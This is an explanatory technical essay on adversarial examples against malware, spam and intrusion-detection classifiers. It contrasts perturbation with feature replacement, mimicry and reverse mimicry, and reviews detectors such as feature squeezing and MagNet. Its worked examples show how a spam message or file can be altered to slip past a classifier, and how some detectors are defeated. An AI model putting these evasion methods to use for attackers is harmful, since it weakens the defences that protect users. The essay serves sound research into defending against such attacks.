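# Replacing Features Versus Perturbing Them: Adversarial Examples in Malware, Spam and Intrusion Detection

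## Machine-learned security classifiers and adversarial examples

A machine-learned security classifier is a program that labels a file, an email or a network connection as malicious or benign. A training algorithm fits its rules to a large collection of labelled examples, so engineers do not write them by hand. Antivirus products, spam filters and intrusion detection systems use such classifiers, usually alongside older methods such as lists of known malicious files.

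People who send malware and spam can alter it until a classifier mislabels it. An input deliberately changed in this way is called an adversarial example. The change may be a perturbation, which makes small changes to feature values (the numbers that describe the input), usually to many of them, or a replacement, which swaps the values of chosen features for other, often quite different, values. Researchers have proposed many methods for detecting adversarial examples, and designed a good number of them for small shifts. Whether those methods also detect replacements matters to anyone who runs a security classifier, because attackers have little reason to keep their changes small.

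### From object to label

A classifier computes with numbers, so software must first turn each object into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Each entry in the vector is a feature.

Researchers often use a method named EMBER to convert Windows programs into numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) describes the newest version, which represents each file as 2,568 numbers. Four of them are the file's size, its entropy (how random its bytes look, on a scale from 0 to 8), the number of sections it contains and the number of certificates in its digital signature. An invented file might have the values (348160, 7.4, 5, 0). Android apps are usually encoded more simply, as a vector of ones and zeros. Each position stands for one permission, API call (a call to a ready-made function) or similar item, and holds a 1 if the app contains it. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden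 and Cavallaro, 2026) describes this standard encoding, but its own method does not use it.

Email can be represented in a similar way. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's heavily used *Spambase* (1999) describes a message by 57 features: the percentage of its words that match each of 48 chosen words, the percentage of its characters that match each of six chosen characters, and three measures of runs of capital letters. A 200-word message that contains "remove" three times, "order" twice and a longest run of 26 capitals has the values (1.5, 1.0, 26) for those three features.

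For network traffic, the unit is usually the flow, the set of packets that share the same two addresses, two ports and protocol. Wu et al. (2026), in *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP*, use CICFlowMeter, a standard tool that computes 80 statistics per flow. For example, a flow of ten packets spread over two seconds would have a duration of 2.0 seconds, a packet count of 10 and a mean gap of 0.22 seconds between packets. Many networks already produce cruder records of this kind for monitoring. *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025) lists flow size, duration, protocol and addresses among the features these records provide. The records omit most of the connection's content.

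The classifier computes a score from the vector and labels the input malicious if the score reaches a threshold. With invented weights, the score for the email above might be 0.4 times the first feature plus 0.2 times the second plus 0.01 times the third, or 0.60 + 0.20 + 0.26 = 1.06. If the threshold is 1, the classifier labels the message spam. If the spammer rewrites the headline in lower case, so that the longest run of capitals falls to 5, the score drops to 0.85 and the same advertisement goes through.

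A false positive is a benign input labelled malicious, a miss is a malicious input labelled benign, and evasion means causing a miss on purpose. Raising the threshold for labelling an input malicious reduces false positives but increases misses. The UCI Machine Learning Repository calls false positives "very undesirable" in email and reports that allowing none let 20 to 25% of spam through. The classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained caught 94.48% of malware at a threshold that mislabelled 1% of benign files. Their test set held 303,000 files of each kind, so those rates mean roughly 3,000 false positives and 16,700 misses before any attacker tries to evade this classifier. They add that many malware tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

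Overall accuracy can hide all of this. If one connection in a thousand is an attack, a classifier that labels every connection normal is 99.9% accurate. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, therefore reports the false alarm rate and the share of each attack type's samples that the classifier labelled normal.

The word "detector" has two meanings in this literature. Herzog and colleagues use it for the classifier itself, as do Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Elsewhere it means a second mechanism that judges whether someone has altered an input to fool the classifier, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, discusses among the defences against evasion. The unambiguous name for this mechanism is "adversarial-example detector". Readers need to know which meaning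 applies when interpreting results, because the classifier should label undisguised malware as malicious, while the adversarial-example detector should label it as unaltered. The adversarial-example detector also produces its own false positives when it flags unaltered inputs as altered.

### Measuring a change

Researchers use norms to measure how small a change is. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, give the size of a difference vector *d* as (Σ|*dᵢ*|^*p*)^(1/*p*). Setting *p* to 1 or 2 gives the L1 and L2 norms, and L-infinity is the limit as *p* grows. L0 is the number of entries that differ, which is not strictly a norm.

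Suppose a flow has four features (duration, packet count, mean gap and bytes sent), each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. An attacker changes them from (0.20, 0.50, 0.30, 0.70) to (0.22, 0.46, 0.34, 0.70), a difference of (0.02, −0.04, 0.04, 0).

| Norm | What it measures | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of features changed | three entries differ | 3 |
| L1 | summed change | 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.04 | 0.10 |
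| L2 | Euclidean length | √(0.0004 + 0.0016 + 0.0016) | 0.06 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | the larger of 0.02 and 0.04 | 0.04 |

The rescaling is not a formality. In raw units, a thousand extra bytes of file size would swamp any possible change in entropy.

The same change can be small in one norm and large in another. Shifting all 80 statistics of a flow by 0.05 gives an L-infinity size of only 0.05, but an L2 size of about 0.45 and an L0 size of 80. The L-infinity norm is close to useless for yes/no features, since adding a single permission to an Android app already gives its maximum value of 1. These differences can also complicate a guarantee. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) sets the attacker's budget in L-infinity, at 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30, but proves its protection in L2, and warns that the two are not equivalent.

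Limits on the size of a perturbation differ by field. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, compared well-known attacks and found L2 and L-infinity limits for images, L0 for spam and Android malware, and L1 for malicious PDFs. For Windows malware, they count inserted, deleted and substituted bytes, which is an edit distance between files rather than a norm on feature vectors.

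### Feature space and problem space

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) formally distinguishes the problem space from the feature space. The problem space contains real objects, such as programs, messages and traffic. A feature mapping φ takes each object *z* to a vector *x* = φ(*z*) in the feature space. An attack in feature space looks for a difference *d* such that the classifier labels *x* + *d* benign. An attack in problem space has to transform *z* itself into an object *z′* that still does its job and whose vector φ(*z′*) the classifier labels benign.

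For images the distinction hardly matters, because the pixels are the features and it is easy to turn changed pixels back into a picture. For software there is usually no way to turn a feature vector back into an object. One reason is that many objects can share a vector. The Spambase features ignore word order, so a message and its scrambled version have the same vector. In the Android data that Herzog and colleagues used, a vocabulary of the top 10,000 features retained a median of only 27% of an app's feature strings over the test period, and changing only the other strings leaves the vector the same. Another reason is that some vectors match no possible object. For example, a Spambase vector could list a longest run of 40 capitals and a total of 10 capitals, which no email can have.

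Pierazzi and colleagues name four things that an attack on real objects has to specify:

- which transformations are available, for example adding code but not removing it
- which behaviour must survive
- whether the result looks plausible to a person who inspects it
- whether it survives ordinary preprocessing, such as the removal of code that never runs.

They also point out side-effect features, the unplanned changes that come with a planned one. For example, code borrowed from a benign app to add one feature brings others with it. Many traffic statistics also depend on each other, so halving a flow's duration while keeping the same number of packets doubles its packet rate. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) limits the change that the attacker proposes, but a later correction step makes the dependent features consistent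 and can move them further than the limit allows.

Herzog and colleagues treat a feature-space result as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker could do, since a feature vector that evades the classifier need not correspond to a working app. I would add that this holds when the simulated attacker is allowed to change at least as much as a real one can.

 Put a tight norm limit on the simulation and its success rate can err in either direction.

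### Where the small-change assumption came from

Adversarial attacks on spam filters predate those on image classifiers. NIST traces adversarial examples for linear spam filters to 2004, and Serban and colleagues point out that an attacker in that early work might even change every character of a message. The requirement that changes be small came with image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify a picture it had labelled correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) reports that on some datasets the human eye could not tell the altered pictures from the originals. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this definition, describing two pictures that look identical and whose difference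 has a very small norm.

Requiring perturbations to be small makes sense for images. A change that nobody can see makes the classifier's error surprising and leaves the correct label the same. An altered picture of a panda still shows a panda, so an experimenter can test thousands of altered pictures without asking anyone to look at them.

Neither reason applies well to malware. Gimenez and colleagues observe that the victim never looks at the bytes of a malicious file, so a heavily modified file is about as useful to the attacker as a lightly modified one. The file must still run, but the size of the modification is a poor guide to whether it will. Demetrio and colleagues note that one misplaced byte can corrupt a whole program, while a long stretch of bytes appended at the end does no harm. Yet *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth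 Reduction* (2025) still limits the attacker to a norm bound "chosen to preserve malware functionality". No norm bound can ensure that by itself, though the paper also lists working malware as a separate requirement.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) give the fullest criticism of the habit in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked at well over fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them: the attacker receives a randomly drawn input and may change it by no more than a fixed amount under some norm. They then asked which real attackers face such rules, and sorted attackers by what they are free to do. Some must change a given input without anyone noticing. Others may change it visibly as long as the content survives, like someone who streams a pirated boxing match to viewers who will tolerate odd cropping. Others can send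 anything that does not arouse suspicion, or anything that carries a payload, as spammers and malware authors do. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has none of these limits.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find one compelling real example of the first and strictest case. They thought it implausible that malware authors would start from a randomly sampled malicious file and then limit themselves to a few changes in the defender's features. An attacker may not need to change anything, because any classifier with a nonzero error rate already misses some malicious inputs, and the attacker can keep submitting files until one gets through.

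They supported this with a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The best defence then available was designed to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They changed only the background, with no limit on the size of the changes, and every digit stayed readable, but the defence failed every time. The experiment didn't test malware, but it shows that protection against small changes need not extend to large ones that preserve what matters.

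The criticism has limits, some of which its authors state. They exempt earlier work on spam, malware and intrusion detection, including a spam study that limited the number of changed features and gave a realistic reason for doing so. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, defends research on small perturbations as basic science that may bear on security later. The central claim rests on a search that found no good counterexample, so finding one would weaken it. Serban and colleagues go further and hold that small and large changes have the same impact on security because a machine cannot distinguish them. That seems too quick, since adversarial-example detectors are designed to distinguish altered inputs from unaltered ones, and the size of the change may well affect how often they succeed.

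Keeping a perturbation small does matter when the victim will see the result. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a fraudulent email with a bank's logo. A spam filter can catch the fraud by checking whether the logo matches the sender's domain. If the attacker alters the logo slightly, the filter may fail to recognise it while the customer still does. A large change would spoil the fraud. Gilmer and colleagues grant that subtlety can also give an attacker more time or deniability. A file that an analyst will inspect also has to look plausible.

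Even so, a victim may tolerate considerable changes to a page. NIST recounts a study of a commercial classifier for phishing pages, which imitate trusted sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the classifier had marked as uncertain, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made them with relatively simple methods, such as cropping, masking and blurring the images, rather than by computing minimal perturbations.

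## Shifting feature values and replacing them

Masking part of a phishing page puts new pixels where old ones were, whereas a minimal perturbation adjusts the pixels that are already there. Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, give each kind of change its own formula. For a perturbation attack it is

*x∗* = *x* + *d*

where *x* is the original feature vector, *x∗* is the adversarial example and *d* lists the amount by which each feature shifts. They add that the norm of *d* is "usually" small. For a replacement attack it is

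*x∗* = *x*(1 − *m*) + *vm*

The mask *m* is a list of zeros and ones, the same length as *x*, with a 1 at every feature the attacker replaces. The vector *v* holds the new values. Multiplication is entry by entry, so *x*(1 − *m*) keeps the old value where the mask is 0, and *vm* supplies the new value where it is 1. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with physical objects such as specially designed glasses that defeat face recognition.

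The network flow from the previous section can go through both formulas. Its rescaled features (duration, packet count, mean gap, bytes sent) were (0.20, 0.50, 0.30, 0.70), and adding *d* = (0.02, −0.04, 0.04, 0) gave (0.22, 0.46, 0.34, 0.70). Now suppose that the attacker copies the timing of a slow benign connection with the vector *v* = (0.60, 0.50, 0.90, 0.20). Only duration and mean gap are to change, so *m* = (1, 0, 1, 0), and the calculation runs:

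- kept values: *x*(1 − *m*) = (0, 0.50, 0, 0.70)
- new values: *vm* = (0.60, 0, 0.90, 0)
- sum: *x∗* = (0.60, 0.50, 0.90, 0.70)

The benign connection's 0.20 for bytes sent has no effect, because the mask is 0 there.

### Every replacement is also a perturbation

Rearranging the replacement formula gives *x* + *m*(*v* − *x*), so a replacement is a perturbation with *d* = *m*(*v* − *x*). In the example, *d* is (0.40, 0, 0.60, 0). Its L-infinity size is 0.60, compared with 0.04 for the small shift, but it changes two features rather than three.

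Any perturbation can also be written as a replacement by setting *v* to *x* + *d* and using a mask that covers the features that changed. Researchers use both forms for the same attack on images. *CertMask* (2025) writes it with a mask and new content, while *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) writes it as *x* + *d*, with *d* equal to zero outside the mask.

Shifting feature values and replacing them can't be told apart algebraically, so the difference must lie in the rules the attacker works under. One rule is which features may change, since a perturbation attack can often change all of them, while a replacement attack changes a chosen set.

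Perturbing and replacing features also differ in how far each value may move. Under an L-infinity limit of 0.04, a mean gap of 0.30 must stay between 0.26 and 0.34, whereas a replaced value can lie anywhere in the feature's valid range. The same algorithm can do either if its limit is changed. For example, the attack in *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* limits the change to each pixel. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so raising the limit to 1 lets a pixel inside the mask take any value.

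The last difference is where the new value comes from. A perturbed value is the old value plus a correction, so the original can be estimated from it. If the correction is limited to 0.04, a mean gap of 0.34 must have started between 0.30 and 0.38. A replaced value can come from a benign file, or from a search for whatever lowers the classifier's score, and may have no connection to the original value. In *Adversarial Attack with Pattern Replacement*, Dong, Mao and Sun (2019) use a model that generates patterns from examples of another class and puts them in place of the input's own. They tested it on handwritten digits.

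Replacing a feature value can change it only slightly. If an attacker replaces a packet count of 0.50 with a typical benign value of 0.52, the change counts as a replacement because of where the new value came from, but it is tiny by any norm. A defence that guarantees protection against small shifts would cover it. Dong and colleagues call their own patterns "subtle".

### Sparse replacement, mimicry and reverse mimicry

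Replacement attacks on security classifiers differ in how many features they change, where the new values come from and which object they start with. For example, a hypothetical classifier counts the scripts, automatic actions, pages, fonts and comments in a PDF file. A malicious file has the counts (3, 1, 1, 0, 0) and a benign file has (0, 0, 12, 8, 5).

| Attack | Altered counts | Measured from | L0 | L1 | L-infinity | Source of new values |
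|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse replacement | (3, 1, 1, 0, 20) | malicious file | 1 | 20 | 20 | whatever lowers the score most |
| Mimicry | (3, 1, 13, 8, 5) | malicious file | 3 | 25 | 12 | a benign file |
| Reverse mimicry | (1, 1, 12, 8, 5) | benign file | 2 | 2 | 1 | a malicious payload |
| Reverse mimicry | (1, 1, 12, 8, 5) | malicious file | 4 | 26 | 11 | nearly all from the benign file |

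Sparse replacement changes few features, so the L0 norm is small, but it changes them by a lot, so the L-infinity norm is large. The result need not resemble any benign file. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe the same contrast in images. An L1 limit leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like salt-and-pepper noise, while an L2 or L-infinity limit leads to a slight blur over the whole image. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, found an extreme case using keyword counts from PDF files. Against a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features, their method raised the most influential count to its cap of 100 before moving to the next one.

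Mimicry changes many features, so L0 is large and L1 and L2 usually are too, although no single change has to be extreme. The name comes from intrusion detection, where it meant giving malicious packets the characteristics of legitimate traffic to disguise them. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) describes the simplest version for PDF files as copying the whole content of a benign file into the malicious one.

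The altered file in the table still has its three scripts, and it has 13 pages where the benign file has 12. Attackers who modify PDF files mostly add content, because removing it can break the attack. To mimic benign counts, they add a benign vector to the malicious one, so the resulting values only approximate benign ones. Biggio and colleagues note that this restriction to adding content can make legitimate files hard to imitate.

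Reverse mimicry starts from a benign file and puts the malicious payload inside it. Maiorca and Biggio (2017) point out in *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* that this takes only a limited number of structural changes to the benign file. The change is small in every norm when measured from the benign file, but relative to the original malicious file it replaces almost everything except the payload.

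The usual definition of evasion fits this attack badly. The attacker starts with a file that the classifier correctly labels benign, and succeeds by making it malicious while its feature vector stays on the benign side of the boundary. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) defines five robustness properties for malicious PDFs, and none of them covers reverse mimicry, which starts with a benign one. The classification of attackers by Gilmer and colleagues fits better because it accounts for who chooses the starting point. Here the attacker chooses it freely and only has to preserve the payload.

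### The smallest change or the lowest score

An attacker who computes an adversarial example needs a goal for the computation. Two are common:

- smallest change: minimise ‖*d*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*
- lowest malicious score: minimise *g*(*x* + *d*) subject to ‖*d*‖ ≤ ε

Here *f* gives the classifier's label, *y* is the correct label, *g* is the malicious score, ‖*d*‖ is the size of the change under the chosen norm, and ε is the attacker's budget. *AttackBench* (2024) calls these minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks, and considers the minimum-norm problem harder because the attacker has to both find an adversarial example and minimise the change. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that the available algorithms give only an upper bound on the true minimum, so a smaller successful change may exist. NIST traces both goals to 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues minimised the L2 size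 of changes to images and Biggio and colleagues minimised the malicious score.

In the spam example from the previous section, the message scored 1.06 against a threshold of 1, and each capital letter in its longest run added 0.01. If the spammer changes nothing else, the smallest change that gets the message past the filter shortens the run from 26 capitals to 19, for a score of 0.99. A spammer who can remove up to 21 capitals and wants the lowest score would remove all 21 and reach 0.85. If the filter's operator then lowers the threshold to 0.95, the filter catches the message that scored 0.99 but still misses the one that scored 0.85.

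Biggio and colleagues rejected the smallest change as a goal for this reason, and Demontis and colleagues give another. Attackers often cannot inspect the target classifier, so they train a substitute and hope that examples that fool the substitute will also fool the target. Examples that the substitute mislabels with high confidence are more likely to fool the target, but they require more modifications.

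Chasing a low score has its own problem. The search can drift into parts of the feature space that contain almost no training examples, where the substitute's score is a poor guide to the target's. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards resemblance to benign examples. The attacker minimises

*F*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) − (λ/*n*) Σ *k*((*x* − *xᵢ*)/*h*)

In this formula, *x* is the candidate adversarial example and the *xᵢ* are *n* benign examples. The function *k* is large when the candidate is close to one of them, *h* sets how close it must be, and λ sets the weight given to this resemblance. When λ is zero, only the score counts. According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a small λ typically leads to a few insertions and a vector unlike both the malicious and the benign training files, while a larger λ leads to more changes and a vector that is harder to tell from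 a benign one. Raising λ thus moves an attack from sparse replacement towards mimicry.

Biggio and colleagues tested this on 500 malicious and 500 benign PDF files, with classifiers set to mislabel 0.5% of benign files. With λ, the weight on the mimicry term, set to zero, adding 5 to 10 keywords almost always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. The mimicry term made that attack less efficient. It helped against neural networks and some other nonlinear classifiers, because a search guided by the score alone got stuck where the score hardly varied. They changed only feature values and built no working PDF files, so the experiment is better evidence of how these classifiers compute than of what a malware author could send.

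Neither goal is specific to perturbation or replacement. Minimising the number of changed features produces sparse replacement, and a small L-infinity budget produces an ordinary perturbation even when the goal is the lowest score. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) minimises the number of changed binary features while keeping a second function's score below a threshold. An attacker can use such a constraint to evade an adversarial-example detector as well as the classifier.

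### Hard cases

Whether a change is a perturbation or a replacement can depend on how software turns the object into numbers.

A yes/no feature, such as an Android permission, is either 0 or 1, so every change is a full swap and the L0 and L1 distances are equal. The attacker chooses only which features to change (the mask), and mimicry means choosing features that a benign app has. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (2018) lets the attacker turn features on but never off, so that the program keeps working. Two of its methods take small steps through fractional values and then round to 0 or 1, so the search looks like a perturbation although the result is a set of full swaps. It also describes searching directly among vectors of zeros and ones. For such features, the useful distinction is between changing few of them and changing many.

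Software often encodes a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, known as a one-hot code. With three network protocols, TCP might be (1, 0, 0), UDP (0, 1, 0) and ICMP (0, 0, 1). Any switch between them has an L2 size of 1.41. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) identifies this as a problem for attacks with a single L2 budget, since much smaller changes to numeric features can fool the same classifier. Numbering the protocols 1, 2 and 3 would not help, because it would make ICMP twice as far from TCP as UDP is. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (2024) warns about this kind of unintended order.

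A change of category is best treated as replacement, with a mask that covers the category's whole code, because changing entries separately could produce (1, 1, 0), which matches no protocol. For mixed data, *CaFA* (2025) limits the largest rescaled change among ordered features and separately minimises the number of features changed. These measures can still understate how much must change when a category is replaced. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) points out that the protocol restricts which services and packet flags a connection can have, so changing the protocol may force other changes.

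**Appended bytes.** Adding bytes to the end of a program makes it longer, so the result can't be written as *x* + *d*, which requires *x* and *d* to have the same length. Demetrio and colleagues therefore write the altered program as *h*(*x*; *d*), where *h* is a manipulation such as appending bytes and *d* holds its settings. The appended bytes are new content to a classifier that reads raw bytes, but may be only a slight shift to one that reads summary features. For example, a thousand extra bytes raise the size of a 348,160-byte file by 0.3%. *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* (2024) describes an attack on raw-byte classifiers that gradually adjusts the numerical vectors representing the appended bytes, then rounds each to the nearest vector of a real byte.

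The example message of 200 words contained "remove" three times, which gave that feature a value of 1.5. Changing one occurrence to either "delete" or "rem0ve" lowers the value to 1.0. Neither new word is among the 48 that Spambase counts, so the two edits produce identical vectors, and both are modest shifts. A classifier that reads characters would receive one new character from the misspelling and several from the synonym. One that looks up each word in a fixed vocabulary might receive a related word from the synonym but only an "unknown word" code from the misspelling. The L0 limit that Demetrio and colleagues report for spam counts the words modified or inserted, so it treats each word as one replaceable unit.

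Delaying a packet by 3 milliseconds is clearly a perturbation, but rounding can enlarge or erase its effect on the recorded value. If the monitoring software rounds gaps to the nearest 10 milliseconds, a delay that lengthens a gap from 14 to 17 milliseconds moves the recorded value from 10 to 20, while one that lengthens it from 16 to 19 leaves it at 20. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) goes further and sorts every numeric feature into bins, which it treats as categories. In a one-hot code, moving to the next bin is as large a change as moving fifty bins away. Attackers may not be able to choose timing freely, since Sheatsley and colleagues count round-trip times among the features outside an attacker's control.

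The distinction between shifting a value and replacing it is clearest for numeric features with a wide range, such as file size or duration, because they allow both small shifts and large substitutions. For yes/no and categorical features, the distinction depends only on how many features change and how those features were chosen.

### Patches, unrestricted attacks and problem-space attacks

A patch is a replacement whose mask covers one connected region of an image. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes it as "completely replacing a part of the image". Most security features have no spatial layout, so duration, for example, is not next to packet count. A block of appended bytes is probably the nearest equivalent to a patch.

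"Unrestricted" is a broader term. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) applies it to any realistic image that the classifier labels differently from a human. This includes small perturbations. It also includes images made from scratch, such as a newly manufactured stop sign in a different font, which have no original *x* to shift or replace. *SCOOTER* (2025) found discussions of the term imprecise and proposed a stricter definition that requires an original image, which excludes those made from scratch.

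"Problem-space" describes where the attacker makes the change, which can be either a shift or a replacement. An attacker who plans to replace two features may end up changing twenty because of the side effects that Pierazzi and colleagues describe.

Perturbation and replacement are not a standard pair of terms. Liu and colleagues use the pair as one of five ways to sort attacks. NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and uses "perturbations" even for black and white stickers on road signs, which fit the replacement formula. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) divides adversarial examples into perturbation-based and unrestricted, and places attacks with an L0 limit in the first group, so sparse replacement would count as perturbation. When a paper reports that a defence stops perturbations, readers can tell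 only from the norm and budget in its experiments whether the defence was tested against a few large changes.

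## How detectors of small perturbations work

An adversarial-example detector has to judge whether an input was altered without seeing the original. It computes a score from the input, usually using the classifier's output or internal values, and flags the input if the score crosses a threshold. The best-known methods date from 2017 to 2019 and come mostly from image recognition.

Researchers tested these detectors on a small set of standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every feature by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Carlini-Wagner has separate versions for the L0, L2 and L-infinity norms. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few of the most influential features by a large amount.

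JSMA and the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner therefore produce sparse replacements, although papers on small perturbations routinely include these attacks. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, measured the difference on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner changed about 99% of the pixel values by little more than 1% of their range, while the L0 version changed about 2% of them by as much as 65 to 71% of the range.

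### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues coarsen ("squeeze") the input, run the classifier on both versions and compare the outputs. One way to squeeze a feature between 0 and 1 is to reduce it to *i* bits by multiplying it by 2^*i* − 1, rounding to a whole number and dividing by 2^*i* − 1. With two bits, only the values 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1 remain. In the network flow from the earlier sections, the original mean gap of 0.30 and the perturbed one of 0.34 both become 0.33, so rounding erases the shift. The replacement value of 0.90 becomes 1, which is still far from the original.

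The statistic is

score(*x*) = ‖*p*(*x*) − *p*(*s*(*x*))‖₁

where *s*(*x*) is the squeezed input and *p* gives the classifier's probability for each class. Suppose the classifier gives a flow a 0.70 probability of being benign and 0.30 of being malicious, but 0.15 and 0.85 after rounding. The score is 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10, on a scale from 0 to 2. A defender who uses several kinds of squeezing takes the highest score.

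Xu and colleagues set the threshold so that no more than 5% of legitimate inputs exceed it, which requires no adversarial examples. The method assumes that squeezing undoes the attacker's change but hardly affects the classifier's output on ordinary inputs. It also assumes that the attacker does not know about the squeezing. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Xu and colleagues turned to detection because they did not consider squeezing alone a reliable way to make a classifier robust.

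Their best combinations caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST (handwritten digits), 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet's larger photographs. Performance varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best combination caught every L2 Carlini-Wagner example but only 21% of FGSM examples, which apply a simple small shift. Each of these rates comes from about 50 images. The 5% false positive rate is far above the 0.1% limit that Joyce and colleagues gave for many malware tasks.

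Rounding did poorly against sparse replacement. Rounding to one bit caught about 56% of the L0 Carlini-Wagner examples on MNIST, and rounding to five bits caught at most 10% on CIFAR-10. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, caught at least 98% of those CIFAR-10 examples because it removes isolated odd pixels. However, the filter relies on the spatial layout of pixels, and most security features have no such layout.

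### Reconstruction

*MagNet* (2017) describes a defence that uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input into fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. The defender trains the autoencoder on unaltered inputs only, so it should rebuild those accurately and unusual ones less well. The statistic is the reconstruction error:

*E*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *ae*(*x*)‖

Here *ae*(*x*) is the rebuilt input, and the norm is L1 or L2. The threshold is set so that the error exceeds it on no more than a chosen fraction of a separate set of unaltered inputs. That fraction was 0.1% for MNIST and 0.5% for CIFAR-10.

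Some adversarial examples have a small reconstruction error. For these, MagNet compares the classifier's output on the input, *P*, with its output on the rebuilt version, *Q*. It measures the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q*, and KL(*P*, *M*) = Σ *Pᵢ* log(*Pᵢ*/*Mᵢ*). The divergence is zero when the two outputs agree. If the classifier is almost certain both times, the divergence is tiny even when its raw scores have moved a good deal. MagNet therefore divides the raw scores by a "temperature" of 10 or 40 before turning them into probabilities, which makes the probabilities less extreme.

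MagNet also passes the rebuilt version of every unflagged input to the classifier. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains that the detector is meant to catch large perturbations and the rebuilding to correct small ones. MagNet's published success rates count both detected and corrected examples, so they are not detection rates. On MNIST, the defence detected or corrected at least 99% of the examples from every attack except the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner, where the rate was 92%. On CIFAR-10, the rates ranged from 76.3% to 100%, with 77.5% for the L0 attack, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%.

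These detectors assume that an attack moves the input away from the region where ordinary data lie, and that the further it moves, the easier it is to detect. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report in *Nowhere to Hide* that MagNet detected every FGSM example at ε = 32 but only 3% at ε = 16. They conclude that reconstruction error suits large perturbations, while comparing outputs before and after a transformation suits small ones. Their own detector computes both measures and flags inputs whose pair of values is unusual among benign images.

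Reconstruction's ability to catch a change depends on the shape of the change as well as its size, so it may miss some replacements even when they are large. According to *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018), MagNet was less effective against the concentrated changes that an L1 limit produces than against attacks with an L2 limit.

### Stability under noise

A perturbation computed for one exact input may stop working if the input changes slightly. A test presented at a 2019 machine learning conference uses this idea. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran, 2019) explains the mathematics of the test, then attacks the test. The test uses logits, the raw class scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

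Let *z*(*x*) be the logit of some other class minus the logit of the predicted class. The detector makes many copies of the input, each with random noise *δ* added, and averages

(*z*(*x* + *δ*) − *z*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*

over the copies. The constants *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *z*(*x* + *δ*) − *z*(*x*) on benign inputs. The detector flags the input if the average reaches a threshold *τ* for any class other than the predicted one. A security classifier usually has only one other class, so the test measures whether noise pushes a "benign" input towards "malicious" more than it normally would.

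For example, a flow labelled benign might have logits of 2.0 for benign and 1.0 for malicious, so *z* is −1.0. If the logits average 1.6 and 1.4 under noise, *z* rises by 0.8 to −0.2. If the usual rise is 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the statistic is 3.5, and a detector with a threshold of 3 would flag the flow.

The original evaluation on CIFAR-10 reported that the test detected 99% of adversarial examples at a 1% false positive rate. Hosseini and colleagues reran the test on Carlini-Wagner examples at the same false positive rate. The test detected 96.6% of them with moderate noise but 38.2% with noise a tenth as strong, so the defender has to choose a suitable noise level. Hosseini and colleagues also defeated the test with an attack designed around it.

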